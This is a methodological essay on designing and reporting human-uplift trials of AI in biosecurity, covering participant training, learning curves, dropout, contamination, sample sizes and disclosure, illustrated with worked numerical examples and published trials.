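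average success = (1/L) ∫ p(h) dh = p_max − (p_max − p_0) × (τ/L) × e^(−T/τ) × (1 − e^(−L/τ))

The term after the minus sign is the shortfall from the ceiling. Training reduces this shortfall through the factor e^(−T/τ). A longer trial also reduces it, because the early hours, when participants are still learning to use the model, make up a smaller share of the total.

In this invented example, p_0 is 20%, p_max is 50%, τ is 10 hours, and the internet arm succeeds 15% of the time. In a 5-hour trial without training, the shortfall is 30 × 2 × 0.393, or 23.6 points. Average success is 26.4%, so uplift is about 11 points. The table compares this with a 156-hour trial, the same length as Active Site's.

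| Length of trial | Uplift without training | Uplift after 4 hours of training | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 11 points | 19 points | 35 points |
| 156 hours | 33 points | 34 points | 35 points |

Four hours of training add almost 8 points in the short trial and less than 1 point in the long one. If these values were right, the short trial would need about 15.5 hours of training to bring measured uplift within 5 points of the ceiling. A trial that short needs this much training if it is meant to represent someone who has practised for weeks, though few researchers would plan two days of lessons for an afternoon of tasks.

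### What the curve assumes

The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- An hour of practice teaches as much as an hour of instruction, and both lead to the same ceiling.
- Participants spend the whole trial using the model.
- They do not forget what they learned.
- The internet arm does not improve.
- The tasks are equally difficult throughout, and the models stay the same.

The first assumption matters most. Suppose people who only practise settle into habits that keep them from getting past 35%, while trained people can still reach 50%. Training would then raise uplift in the 156-hour trial from about 19 points to about 34, a gain of 15 points, compared with 11 in the short trial. This could happen if untrained participants never discover a useful feature and so never practise it.

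The second assumption is too generous for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues counted 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes of a four-hour session. If participants spend only a tenth of their time with the model, 156 hours in the laboratory give them less than 16 hours of practice. Even if practice taught as well as instruction, uplift would then be about 20 points without training and 25 with it. Researchers should therefore judge whether a trial is long by hours of AI use rather than hours of attendance.

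The equation also does not suit a trial that scores one long project at the end. A participant who wastes the first week may still finish the project in the last week, or may have too little time left to finish it.

### Did practice teach Active Site's participants?

Participants in the AI arm became less convinced over eight weeks that the models helped. Surveys in the second and eighth weeks asked them about confidence of succeeding, the time needed and the number of attempts. If practice had taught them well, they might have become more impressed with the models. Many people also seem to have practised for weeks without ever uploading an image.

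This is weak evidence against the assumption. Participants had probably spent much of the first two weeks measuring liquids and starting to grow cells. By week eight, many had also struggled with DNA assembly, where the models' advice was worse. People could have become better at using the models and still thought less of them because the work had changed. The trial did not repeat a test of AI skill, which would have shown whether participants had improved.

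The models may have helped participants early in the trial. The median time to pass the first task, measuring tiny volumes of liquid, was about two days in the AI arm and three in the internet arm. Those who passed needed a median of five attempts with AI and eight without it. The advantage is uncertain because a separate comparison of average times found no clear difference. If it is real, it appeared too soon for practice during the trial to explain much of it.

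### AI skill, subject knowledge and progress on a task

Results can improve during a trial for reasons that have nothing to do with AI skill.

| What improves | Who improves | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill in using AI | Mainly the AI arm | Repeat the competence check with a different household fault |
| Knowledge of the subject | Both arms | Give everyone a similar subject task early and late, without AI |
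| The answer to the current task | Both arms, starting again with each task | Collect answers at intervals while people work |

Participants can learn a lot during a trial. By the end of Active Site's trial, 55% of the internet arm had managed to grow cells. Anyone who looked only at the AI arm's improvement would have given the models too much credit, because people also learned much from videos and failed attempts.

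Participants in the AI arm may learn the subject faster because the model explains it well. This is part of uplift rather than leakage, since an attacker would learn from the model in the same way. But it means that a growing gap between the arms doesn't prove that participants are getting better at using AI.

In Scale AI and SecureBio's trial, Zhang and colleagues measured progress within a task by having participants submit their best answer and their confidence in it every 30 minutes. Scores with AI rose over time on most sets of tasks, while scores without AI stayed largely flat. On the long virology design task, scores with AI fell slightly.

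These checkpoints show that extra time helped participants with models more than those without. They do not show that anyone became better at using AI, because a participant could spend two hours questioning a model about one problem and start the next no more skilfully. The later checkpoints may also cover different people and questions, since participants could stop after half an hour without real progress.

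The same trial could provide a better test. Researchers could take the ten people who answered questions over two months and compare their scores at the first 30-minute checkpoint on early and late questions. If those scores rose over time with AI but not without it, that would suggest growing AI skill. But the same ten people alternated between conditions, so any biology they learned from a model could help them on the next question without one, which would shrink the difference between conditions.

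### METR's trials with software developers

The most detailed search for a learning effect was in a programming trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports this METR trial with 16 developers who worked on large public software projects. The developers proposed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

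Staff gave the developers live training in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Staff checked that each developer could prompt it to edit files, and could accept and undo its changes. Most of the developers (93%) had used tools such as ChatGPT before, but only 44% had used Cursor.

Becker and colleagues looked for learning in several ways. Developers with and without previous Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts. The slowdown also stayed about the same when the researchers excluded up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks each developer did. They take this as evidence that the slowdown was not just due to a lack of basic skills that developers could pick up quickly. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers completed only 136 AI-allowed tasks, an average of 8.5 each, so excluding eight removes most of the data.

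The dispute is about the effect of more practice. Becker and colleagues saw no clear change over the first 50 hours with Cursor, counting use before and during the trial. Past 50 hours, developers were faster with AI, by around 25% according to *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison argues that AI tools are much harder to learn than most people expect, and points out that one of the developers who gained most was among the most experienced with Cursor. But the original result past 50 hours came from a single developer. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* adds that a second developer later clarified their hours of use, which makes the result harder to interpret. Becker and colleagues say they have too little data for strong conclusions.

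The curve may have stayed flat over 50 hours because the developers already knew most of what there was to learn, because they were learning too slowly for the trial to detect, or because the tool could give only limited help with this work. The last explanation is plausible because they had worked on their projects for five years on average and slowed down more on tasks they knew well. A novice growing cells has much more to gain from a model's knowledge, so the flat curve is weak evidence about misuse trials. The trial does show that people can pass a check of basic tool use and still do worse with AI than without it.

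The trial also shows why researchers should not measure learning by asking people whether AI helps. After finishing, the developers estimated that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, when it had in fact lengthened them. If experienced professionals can make this mistake, the declining enthusiasm in Active Site's AI arm is weak evidence of whether its members were improving.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, using newer tools.

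| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The difference between the first two rows can't be attributed to learning alone, because the tools had also improved and only some of the original developers came back. The difference between returning and new developers is no better evidence of learning, since the intervals overlap and the new developers worked on smaller and less mature projects.

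METR considers the new data unreliable because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One developer completed none of the tasks on which he or she was not allowed to use AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial gives only very weak evidence of how much.

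As people come to depend on AI, volunteers assigned to the internet arm of a misuse trial may quit or lose interest, and those who stay may be unusually good at working without a model. Active Site's trial showed no sign of uneven dropout, with 12 people in the internet arm and 13 in the AI arm leaving early or missing too many sessions. Researchers should still report dropout separately for each arm, especially in long trials.

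### What fluent users do differently

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, analysed about 27,000 conversations with ChatGPT from May 2023 to July 2025. They used a language model to rate the user's fluency (skill in working with AI) in each conversation. They excluded two large batches of unusual conversations from their main results, such as those using a prompt that had gone viral.

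At least one sign of failure appeared in 64% of fluent users' conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent group. Fluent users also attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point difficulty scale against 1.5, so the higher failure rate doesn't by itself show that they did worse. They refined their requests, questioned answers and pushed back, while the least fluent users mostly accepted the answers they got.

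A failure was invisible if the conversation seemed to end well although the answer was wrong or missed the point. About 86% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22% of the most fluent users'. Multiplying these shares by each group's failure rate gives invisible failures in about 20% of the least fluent users' conversations and 14% of the most fluent users'. Fluent users therefore seem to have had unnoticed failures less often, despite attempting harder work. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency predicted success after adjusting for difficulty, conversation length and other factors.

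Some of this pattern comes from how the study measured fluency. Users who correct the model get credit for fluency, and their corrections also make its failures visible, while users who receive a perfect answer have nothing to correct and may look passive. The study also rated conversations rather than people and did not follow the same users over time, so it cannot show that practice made anyone fluent. The share of highly fluent conversations stayed very low for all 27 months, which suggests that access alone does not produce many skilled users. However, newcomers may have hidden improvement among longer-term users.

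As participants in a misuse trial learn, their chat logs may contain more complaints, more corrections of the model and harder tasks. A rise in recorded failures could therefore be a sign of progress, and researchers should not treat it as evidence that training has worn off. They need to check whether participants catch wrong answers and what participants do next.

### Warm-up tasks and refresher sessions

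A warm-up task gives participants practice before their results count. In the invented example, five hours of warm-up would raise uplift in the 5-hour trial from 11 points to about 21, if practice teaches as well as instruction does. The task should be unrelated to the trial's subject but require the model features participants will need later. Planning repairs to a washing machine is one example. If the warm-up comes after random assignment, the internet arm should do the same task with a search engine, so that both arms get equally used to the room, the rules and the paperwork.

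Researchers should look at what participants do during the warm-up as well as how long they spend on it. Someone who spends five hours pasting in questions and accepting the first answer has mostly practised a bad habit. Repeating the competence check after the warm-up would reveal this.

Refresher sessions are more useful in trials that last for weeks, because participants may forget much of their training, as the programming students did. A refresher of 20 to 30 minutes every two weeks could include a new household problem and a reminder to try each feature. A refresher would also be useful just before participants start a new kind of task, such as the RNA task that Active Site opened in session 23.

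The content of refresher sessions should not depend on mistakes that staff have seen in participants' logs. If staff notice that people are choosing the wrong DNA fragments and hold a session on checking lists of materials, the refresher has become coaching. Writing all the sessions before the trial starts prevents this. Refreshers suit a trial about a motivated actor, who could reread a guide at any time, but they would make participants unrepresentative in a trial about typical users who have never studied one.

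### Early sessions and changes over time

Researchers sometimes want to discard the first sessions because participants were still learning. This is defensible if they decide on it before seeing any results, treat both arms alike and state that the estimate describes people with some practice, but it is a poor substitute for training. Dropping the first two hours of the untrained 5-hour trial would raise uplift from 11 to about 14 points but discard 40% of the data. Two hours of training beforehand would raise it to about 16 points and keep all the data.

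Discarding early sessions makes no sense if later results depend on the work done in them, as when a participant has kept cells alive for weeks. Even for short tasks, it is usually better to keep all the data in the main analysis and drop the early sessions only in a separate check, as Becker and colleagues did.

A plot of success by session, with a line for each arm, is more informative. Unless the tasks are similarly difficult or come in random order, the lines will mostly show which tasks were hard. If the gap between the arms is still growing when the trial ends, the result probably understates uplift for someone who kept practising. A constant gap is harder to interpret, because participants may have finished learning or never started. Repeated competence checks can help distinguish the two.

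Such plots are noisy. With 75 people in each arm, each doing one task per session, and success rates of 45% and 20%, the gap between arms in any one session has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Combining sessions into three or four blocks makes a real trend easier to see.

### New models during the trial

If participants get a better model during a trial, their results can improve in a way that looks like learning. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Participants had GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so any late improvement in the AI arm could have come from practice, the new models or both.

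Researchers can avoid this by keeping the same models throughout, but their results may be out of date by publication. If they add models, they should record which one each participant used and when. They could also give a new model to a random half of the AI arm immediately and to the other half two weeks later. During those two weeks, both halves will have had the same amount of practice, so any difference between them beyond chance must come from the new model.

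Making a model available does not ensure that people use it. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and only 11% of participants used it. A motivated actor would probably hear about a stronger model and try it, so researchers studying such actors should tell participants when they add a new model.

The METR post also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models come out. Newcomers would have less practice than earlier participants, so to compare models fairly, researchers would have to compare participants after the same number of hours of AI use and note each group's experience when it joined.

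## Who gets the training and when

Researchers can train everyone before randomisation, train only the AI arm afterwards, or assign the training itself at random. These schemes measure different things even when the tutorial is identical.

| Who gets the training | What the trial estimates | What quitting during the course does | Cost of a 4-hour course, with 75 people in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
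| Everyone, before randomisation | The effect of AI on people who have taken the course | Changes who enters the trial but keeps the arms comparable | 600 participant-hours |
| Only the AI arm, after randomisation | The combined effect of AI and the course | Removes people from one arm only | 300 participant-hours |
| A random selection of participants | The effect of the course, as well as the effect of AI | Removes people from the trained groups only | Far more participants |

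Training only the AI arm saves hours but has few other advantages. A trial that trains everyone still counts the benefit of better AI skill as part of uplift, and it avoids the leakage and extra confidence that a course for one arm would add. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a researcher who is keen on AI may give the AI arm a richer introduction. This can't happen if the training takes place before anyone knows who will be in which arm.

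Leaving the internet arm untrained saves little time in a long trial. With 75 people in each arm, a trial as long as Active Site's takes 23,400 participant-hours, and training the internet arm as well adds about 1%. In a five-hour trial it adds 40%, so researchers may be tempted to skip it.

If researchers randomise participants before training both arms, those who already know they won't get a model may pay less attention to the training or leave.

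### What dropout does

Suppose 20% of volunteers would quit during a two-day course. They would succeed at the trial task 5% of the time with a model and 2% without one. The other 80% are more persistent and would succeed 30% of the time with a model and 12% without. Across all volunteers, the rates are 25% and 10%, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. For simplicity, assume that the course doesn't change anyone's chances.

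If everyone takes the two-day course before randomisation, only those persistent enough to finish it enter the trial, which then measures an uplift of 18 points. That figure is correct for people who finish the course, and they may resemble a motivated actor more closely than the average volunteer does.

If only the AI arm takes the course and those who quit are left out, the analysis compares the persistent people in that arm with everyone in the internet arm. The success rates are then 30% and 10%, but the 20-point difference is not the correct uplift for any group. Researchers should instead use an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the arm they were assigned to. Counting those who quit as failures gives 24% against 10%, and the 14-point difference is a fair estimate of the effect of offering people a course and a model.

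Hong and colleagues followed this rule in the Active Site trial, even for two members of the AI arm who withdrew within 48 hours without using a model.

The same problem arises if researchers exclude people who fail a competence check after randomisation. Excluding them from the AI arm would leave equally unskilled people in the internet arm. Researchers can safely exclude people before randomisation, because that only changes whom the results apply to.

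### How leaked subject knowledge changes the result

Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet and 25% succeed with a model, so the true uplift is 15 percentage points. Researchers give the AI arm a tutorial whose examples happen to teach some biology, which raises the success rate by 5 points. If we ignore any improvement in AI skill for now, the AI arm succeeds 30% of the time, and the measured uplift is 20 points. If both arms take the tutorial, the rates are 30% and 15%, and the measured uplift is the true 15 points.

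This works only if the effects add, meaning that the leaked knowledge helps someone with a model as much as someone without one. It might help people with a model less, because the model would have supplied the same facts, or more, because people who know some biology can ask the model better questions and spot its mistakes.

| Value of the leaked knowledge | AI arm | Internet arm | Measured uplift |
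|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points in both arms | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| 1 point with a model, 5 without | 26% | 15% | 11 points |
| 10 points with a model, 5 without | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

Even when the effects add, the ratio changes. The true ratio is 2.5 (25% to 10%), but it falls to 2 (30% to 15%) after both arms take the leaky tutorial. If the leaked knowledge instead multiplied everyone's chances by 1.5, the ratio would stay at 2.5, but the difference would grow from 15 to 22.5 percentage points. When a model helps, a leak that raises the internet arm's success rate must distort the difference, the ratio, or both.

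It is therefore better to prevent leakage than to rely on it cancelling out. Household examples, such as the bicycle, prevent it because they contain no biology.

Researchers who train the AI arm to use the models should give the internet arm a comparable session. It could be the same length, with the same instructor and the same faulty bicycle, but teach people to search for repair guides, judge videos and read manuals. Both arms would then get similar attention and practice at solving problems. A good lesson might make the internet arm better at searching than most people. That extra skill suits a trial about a motivated actor, who would also practise searching, but it could lead the trial to understate uplift for a typical user.

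### Training people who then can't use AI

When everyone trains first, half of the participants spend hours learning to use a tool and then find out that they can't use it in the trial. Some may be disappointed and try less hard. If this lowered the internet arm's success rate from 10% to 8%, the measured uplift would rise from 15 points to 17. Others may try harder to prove that they don't need AI, which would reduce the measured uplift. *Principles and Guidelines* lists both reactions as threats to a trial.

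There is little sign that disappointment affected the Active Site trial. Participants' average ratings of their own effort fell from 5.7 in both arms to 5.4 in the internet arm and 5.1 in the AI arm. However, every participant had taken the course, so the ratings can't show how untrained people would have felt about being assigned to the internet arm.

Researchers can reduce disappointment by telling volunteers at the start that only half will get a model. Active Site turned away anyone who would not accept random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests offering the internet arm access to AI after the study. In a misuse trial, that access should be limited to public models with their safeguards on. Researchers could also offer a course that covers both AI and web searching, so that everyone learns something they can use.

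Training may also tempt people in the internet arm to use AI secretly. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) quotes a practitioner who expects cheating to be a bigger problem in these studies than in drug trials. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas the comparison group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug.

In its exit survey, Active Site asked the 76 people in the internet arm whether they had used an AI tool during the study. Of these, 65 said they never had, two said they had used one once, and two said they had used one occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Answers are missing for the other seven. The survey can't rule out unreported use at home.

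If a share c of the internet arm benefits from AI as much as the AI arm does, then

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift.

If the true uplift were 15 points, four AI users among 76 people would reduce the measured uplift to 14.2 points. If the seven people who gave no answer had also used AI, it would fall to 12.8 points. The real loss was probably smaller, because someone who asks a chatbot one question gets much less from it than someone who uses one for eight weeks. Contamination on this scale could not have hidden a large effect. Nobody knows whether the course encouraged this AI use, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

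The practitioners suggested several ways to limit contamination:

- Block AI tools on devices that the study provides.
- Keep the arms apart, for example by scheduling them at different times.
- Monitor the internet arm's use of AI.
- Offer an amnesty after the study, so that people can admit to using AI without losing pay.

Active Site used the first measure and put the arms in separate rooms. Zhang and colleagues logged every call to the models on their platform, though participants could have used other models elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues argue that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat because they were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results.

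Some practitioners also removed people in the internet arm who broke the rules by using AI. This can bias the result, because those people may have been struggling most. If so, removing them would raise the internet arm's success rate and lower the measured uplift. Keeping everyone in the main analysis is safer, and researchers can use participants' admissions of AI use in a separate check. For this check, they divide the measured uplift by the difference between the arms in the share of people who used AI. If everyone in the AI arm and 5% of the internet arm used it, they would divide by 0.95. This corrects too much if the rule-breakers hardly used AI.

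### Crossing AI access with training

A crossed design randomises both AI access and training, which produces four groups. In the invented results below, the tutorial improves AI skill but also unintentionally teaches some subject knowledge.

| | Untrained | Trained | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| AI | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Uplift | 15 points | 20 points | 5 points |

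People without a model can't use AI skill, so the 5 points they gain from training must come from something else, such as leaked knowledge or confidence. People with a model gain 10 points. If 5 of those points come from the same other sources, the remaining 5 come from using AI better. None of the simpler designs can separate these effects. A trial that trained everyone would measure 20 points of uplift, and one that trained only the AI arm would measure 25.

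The difficulty is the number of people required. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number.

| Comparison | Rates | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| AI against internet, both untrained | 25% and 10% | 97 |
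| Trained against untrained, both with AI | 35% and 25% | 326 |
| Trained against untrained, both without AI | 15% and 10% | 683 |
| Whether training changes uplift | 20 points and 15 points | 1,986 |

The last comparison needs all four groups, nearly 8,000 people in total. It tests an interaction, meaning the effect of one thing depends on another. *Principles and Guidelines* says an interaction takes about four times the sample of a main effect, but this assumes the two are equally large. Here the interaction is much smaller than the uplift. The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI, which would raise the first two numbers in the table to about 165 and 553.

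The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median sample of 110 people, and only three had more than 1,000. Time is also a problem. METR (2026) notes that companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

Leaving out the trained internet group reduces the number of participants needed to 749, with 326 in each of the two AI groups and 97 in the internet group. That is still almost five times as many as Active Site recruited. This design measures the effect of training on participants who have AI, but not how much of that effect is leakage, so the tutorial's examples have to be free of biology.

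Most teams would do better to study training separately. Everyone would have a model, and a random half would take the course before an afternoon of harmless computer tasks. Graded scores contain more information than success or failure, so the study would need fewer people. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when earlier evidence is lacking, which requires 99 to 175 people per group. The result might not apply to laboratory work, but it would show whether the course teaches anything useful, and the team could reuse the course in later trials.

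Researchers could also measure what people do instead of whether they succeed. If training raised the share of people who upload a photograph from 60% to 85%, a study would need only 47 people in each group to detect it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends this kind of descriptive result, though better habits would not prove that people's results improved.

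### Whether any misuse trial has randomised training

No published misuse trial appears to have randomly assigned participants to receive training or not. Gupta and colleagues tabulate studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift from 2023 to 2026. The designs they describe compare people with and without AI rather than trained and untrained people. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, 15 were randomised trials comparing AI access with a control group.

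An unpublished trial may have tested the effect of training. Three of those 16 studies were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons, and published descriptions often leave out details of the method. For now, the evidence that training changes a trial's result comes from other fields, such as the experiment in which law students benefited from a model only after a ten-minute lesson.

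### Measuring AI skill before training

The practitioners described four ways to deal with differences in AI skill, which Paskov and colleagues list as options. Researchers can select participants by skill, balance skill between the arms when they randomise, give everyone introductory training, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Selection and training change how skilled the participants are, and therefore which kind of actor the results apply to. Balancing and adjustment make the comparison more precise without changing participants' skill.

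Measuring participants' skill before training shows how skilled they were when recruited, and measuring it again afterwards shows how much the course changed it. The competence check works better for this than a questionnaire about past experience. In the Active Site trial, self-reported experience did not clearly change the effect of model access (P = 0.12), and if anything, experienced participants gained less from the models.

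Researchers can balance skill between the arms by stratifying, which means dividing participants into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half and randomising within each. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this for trials with fewer than 500 people, with randomisation in small blocks so that each half splits evenly between the arms. Active Site stratified only by morning or afternoon session, for practical reasons.

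Stratifying matters most in very small trials. With ten people, five of them skilled, simple randomisation would put at least four of the skilled people in the same arm about 21% of the time. With 75 people in each arm, the share of skilled people in the AI arm rarely differs from the overall share by more than 8 percentage points. If skilled people succeed 35% of the time with a model and unskilled people 15%, an 8-point difference shifts the arm's success rate by only 1.6 points.

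If everyone trains before randomisation, researchers should stratify on the second test, because it measures the skill people bring to the task. In the other two schemes, they have to use the first test. By the second test, training has already affected only some participants' scores, so adjusting for those scores would remove part of the effect the trial is supposed to measure.

Researchers can also report uplift separately for people who scored high and low on the first test. A larger uplift among the high scorers would not prove that training produces uplift, since high scorers may also be more patient or better at reasoning.

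## Reporting the training and judging a finished trial

Readers can't tell whom an uplift figure applies to unless the researchers describe how they prepared participants. Even careful comparisons of studies can leave this out. For example, Gupta and colleagues' table of uplift studies has columns for sample size, design, statistical methods, findings and models, but none for training.

### What to disclose

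The 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, were written for benchmarks. For uplift studies, there is only provisional advice based on interviews. That advice is to disclose the AI training that participants received, their prior AI experience, which models the AI arm could use, whether safeguards were on, and whether participants had extra tools.

Researchers could follow this advice by writing "participants received AI training", which might mean ten minutes or ten hours. A more useful report would cover the following:

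- Who took the training, and whether they took it before or after random assignment.
- How many hours it lasted. For self-paced lessons, this means the time people actually spent.
- The materials, including exercises and written guidance.
- The results of any competence check, including how many people failed and what happened to them.
- Participants' earlier experience with AI, as a breakdown rather than an average.
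- Help during the task: who gave it, to which arm, how often and about what.
- What staff told participants about refused requests.
- How many people used each feature, such as images, documents, web search and agents.
- The models, safeguards and extra tools, with the dates of any changes.

If a trial had no tutorial or no competence check, the report should say so. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the trial skipped that step or the report didn't mention it.

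### What researchers can withhold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information into three tiers. The first is for the public, the second is for trusted groups such as government agencies and other developers, and the third is for those directly responsible for a model's safety.

The public tier includes participants' expertise in biology and how much training or experience they had with the model. Researchers may keep this description general if the results would otherwise draw attention to a dangerous capability. Detailed methods of uplift studies belong in the second tier or stay private. Specific weaknesses in a model go in the third tier, at least until the developer fixes them or a set period, such as 12 months, passes.

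A tutorial could belong in either of the first two tiers, since it is both part of participants' training and a detail of the method. It makes sense to choose the tier based on the tutorial's contents. A lesson about a bicycle can be public. Prompts tested on a dangerous task should go only to trusted experts, though researchers can still publish how many hours participants spent learning to use them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar compromise for techniques that make a model more capable, because experts disagreed about whether to publish them.

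Some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is especially sensible for participants' training, because weak training can explain why a trial found no uplift but rarely accounts for a large uplift. A developer that cites a null result as a reason to release a model with fewer safeguards should therefore describe the training in full.

### How two published trials compare with the list

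In the table below, "not found" means that the information is not in the paper. The researchers may still have taken the step.

| Item | Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Zhang and colleagues (Scale AI and SecureBio) |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the training | Partly disclosed: usually given as both arms, once as the AI arm only | Not found |
| Hours | Disclosed: four | Not found |
| Materials | Partly disclosed: topics only | Not found |
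| Competence check | Not found | Not found |
| Earlier AI experience | Partly disclosed: self-reported, without a breakdown | Partly disclosed: "some" people had experience |
| Help during the task | Disclosed: no technical instruction from staff | Not found |
| Guidance on refusals | Not found | Not found |
| Features used | Partly disclosed: images, except those sent to Claude | Partly disclosed: Deep Research only |
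| Models, safeguards and tools | Partly disclosed: models named and classifiers off, but refusal training not mentioned | Partly disclosed: models named, but safeguards not described |

Active Site's report is the more informative of the two. Its most important gap is the competence check. It also doesn't show how much AI experience participants already had, so a typical participant might have used chatbots every day or hardly ever.

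Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Both teams kept chat logs, so they could probably count how many people used each feature without collecting new data.

People who helped write STREAM also worked on both trials, so ignorance of its advice is unlikely to explain the gaps. The advice may be too brief. Active Site's paper follows most of the advice and still leaves out the competence check.

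### Signs of too little preparation

The results can provide clues about preparation, especially when the report leaves gaps. Each clue also has an innocent explanation.

If a model scores higher alone than people do when using it, the participants may not have known how to get its best answers. Models scored higher alone on several tests in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial, though participants couldn't know in advance which model was best. The gap may also arise because people and models took slightly different tests. In the long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, so they scored people on seven criteria for that part and models on ten.

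This sign can be missing because of how the models are scored. In the same task, people using models beat the models' average, but counting refusals as zero had lowered that average. A fairer comparison would test the model that participants used most on the same questions, with the same scoring.

Unused features can also suggest that the training fell short, but a feature may not have suited the task, or staff may have discouraged its use, as they did with Deep Research. Researchers can look for moments when the feature would clearly have helped, such as when someone typed three paragraphs describing what a flask looked like instead of uploading a photo.

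If success is still rising when the trial ends, participants may still have been learning to use the models. In the eight-week Active Site trial, the median time to succeed at growing cells was about 31 days in the AI arm and 45 days in the internet arm. But participants had to keep the cells alive through three rounds of dividing and regrowing them, which takes time however well someone uses a chatbot.

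Sometimes the AI arm gets further through a task without finishing it more often. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate than the internet arm on 21 of them, all except the last step of DNA assembly. In the RNA measurement task, 18% of the AI arm reached an intermediate goal, compared with 9% of the internet arm. Better preparation might have turned some of this progress into finished tasks, but the last steps may have depended more on manual skill, or participants may have run out of time. The lead on 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

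Overconfidence can also be a sign that participants couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people using models scored about 0.45 on average when they said they were 100% confident. But people without models were also overconfident, scoring about 0.35 at the same level of confidence, so the questions may have been hard for novices to judge with or without AI.

### Signs of too much preparation

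Near-identical prompts suggest that participants were following a script, which counts as coaching if staff wrote it for the task. But prompts can also match because people with the same assignment often paste it into the chat window, so researchers should remove any text copied from the task sheet before comparing prompts.

If a participant uses a technical term in a prompt before it appears in the model's answers or on any page the participant has opened, staff may have supplied subject knowledge. The participant may also have known the term already, for example from a biology class.

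Active Site kept all but two of the study staff unaware of who was in which arm. The two exceptions collected samples and had no part in designing the study or assessing results. This made staff less likely to help one arm more than the other, but it would not prevent them from helping both.

### How much could poor use have hidden?

Readers can estimate how much a result might change if only some participants used the models well. Let w be the share who did. Then

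measured uplift = w × (uplift among good users) + (1 − w) × (uplift among the others).

In the Active Site trial, the AI arm's success rate at growing cells was 13.5 percentage points higher than the internet arm's. About 60% of the AI arm uploaded at least one image. If those uploaders used the models well and the rest gained nothing, the uplift among uploaders would be 13.5 ÷ 0.6 = 22.5 points. For an actor who resembles the uploaders, the trial's 13.5-point estimate would be 9 points too low.

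| Share who used the models well | Uplift among the others | Uplift among good users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None left | 13.5 points |
| 75% | 0 points | 18 points |
| 60% | 0 points | 22.5 points |
| 60% | 5 points | 19.2 points |
| 60% | −5 points | 25.8 points |

Both assumptions behind the 22.5 points are doubtful. Uploading an image is a poor test of good use, since a participant can upload a photograph and then ignore the answer, or describe the problem well in words alone. The 60% also leaves out images sent to Claude.

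Uploads did not predict success either. If the assumptions were right, and uploaders would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, about 78% of uploaders and 55% of the others would have succeeded, or an odds ratio of roughly 1.7 per standard deviation of uploading. Hong and colleagues found 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.52. The comparison is rough because they counted images instead of dividing people into uploaders and others. People who were struggling may also have uploaded more. Still, the data don't support the idea that only uploaders benefited.

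It is also unlikely that the others gained nothing, since participants didn't need a photograph to get instructions for growing cells. The 22.5-point figure is too high if they gained something and too low if bad advice harmed them.

The calculation doesn't make the evidence any stronger. The 95% confidence interval for the original difference runs from −1.8 to 28.1 points. Dividing both ends by 0.6 gives −3 to 47, so the result is still compatible with no effect. The calculation also can't turn a null result into uplift. On the core tasks, the AI arm did 1.4 points worse, and dividing by 0.6 changes that deficit to 2.3 points.

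Even if the 22.5-point difference were correct, training everyone might not produce it, because the people who chose to upload images may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Wording the conclusion

The main conclusion should say how participants were prepared, either in the same sentence as the result or in the next, because many people will read only the abstract. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend being clear about what a trial is large enough to show.

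For a null result, Active Site's main finding could read:

Novices who had taken a four-hour general course in using AI completed the core tasks about as often with AI (5.2%) as without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, so a benefit remains possible. The trial did not test participants' AI skill after the course, and better-prepared people might have gained more.

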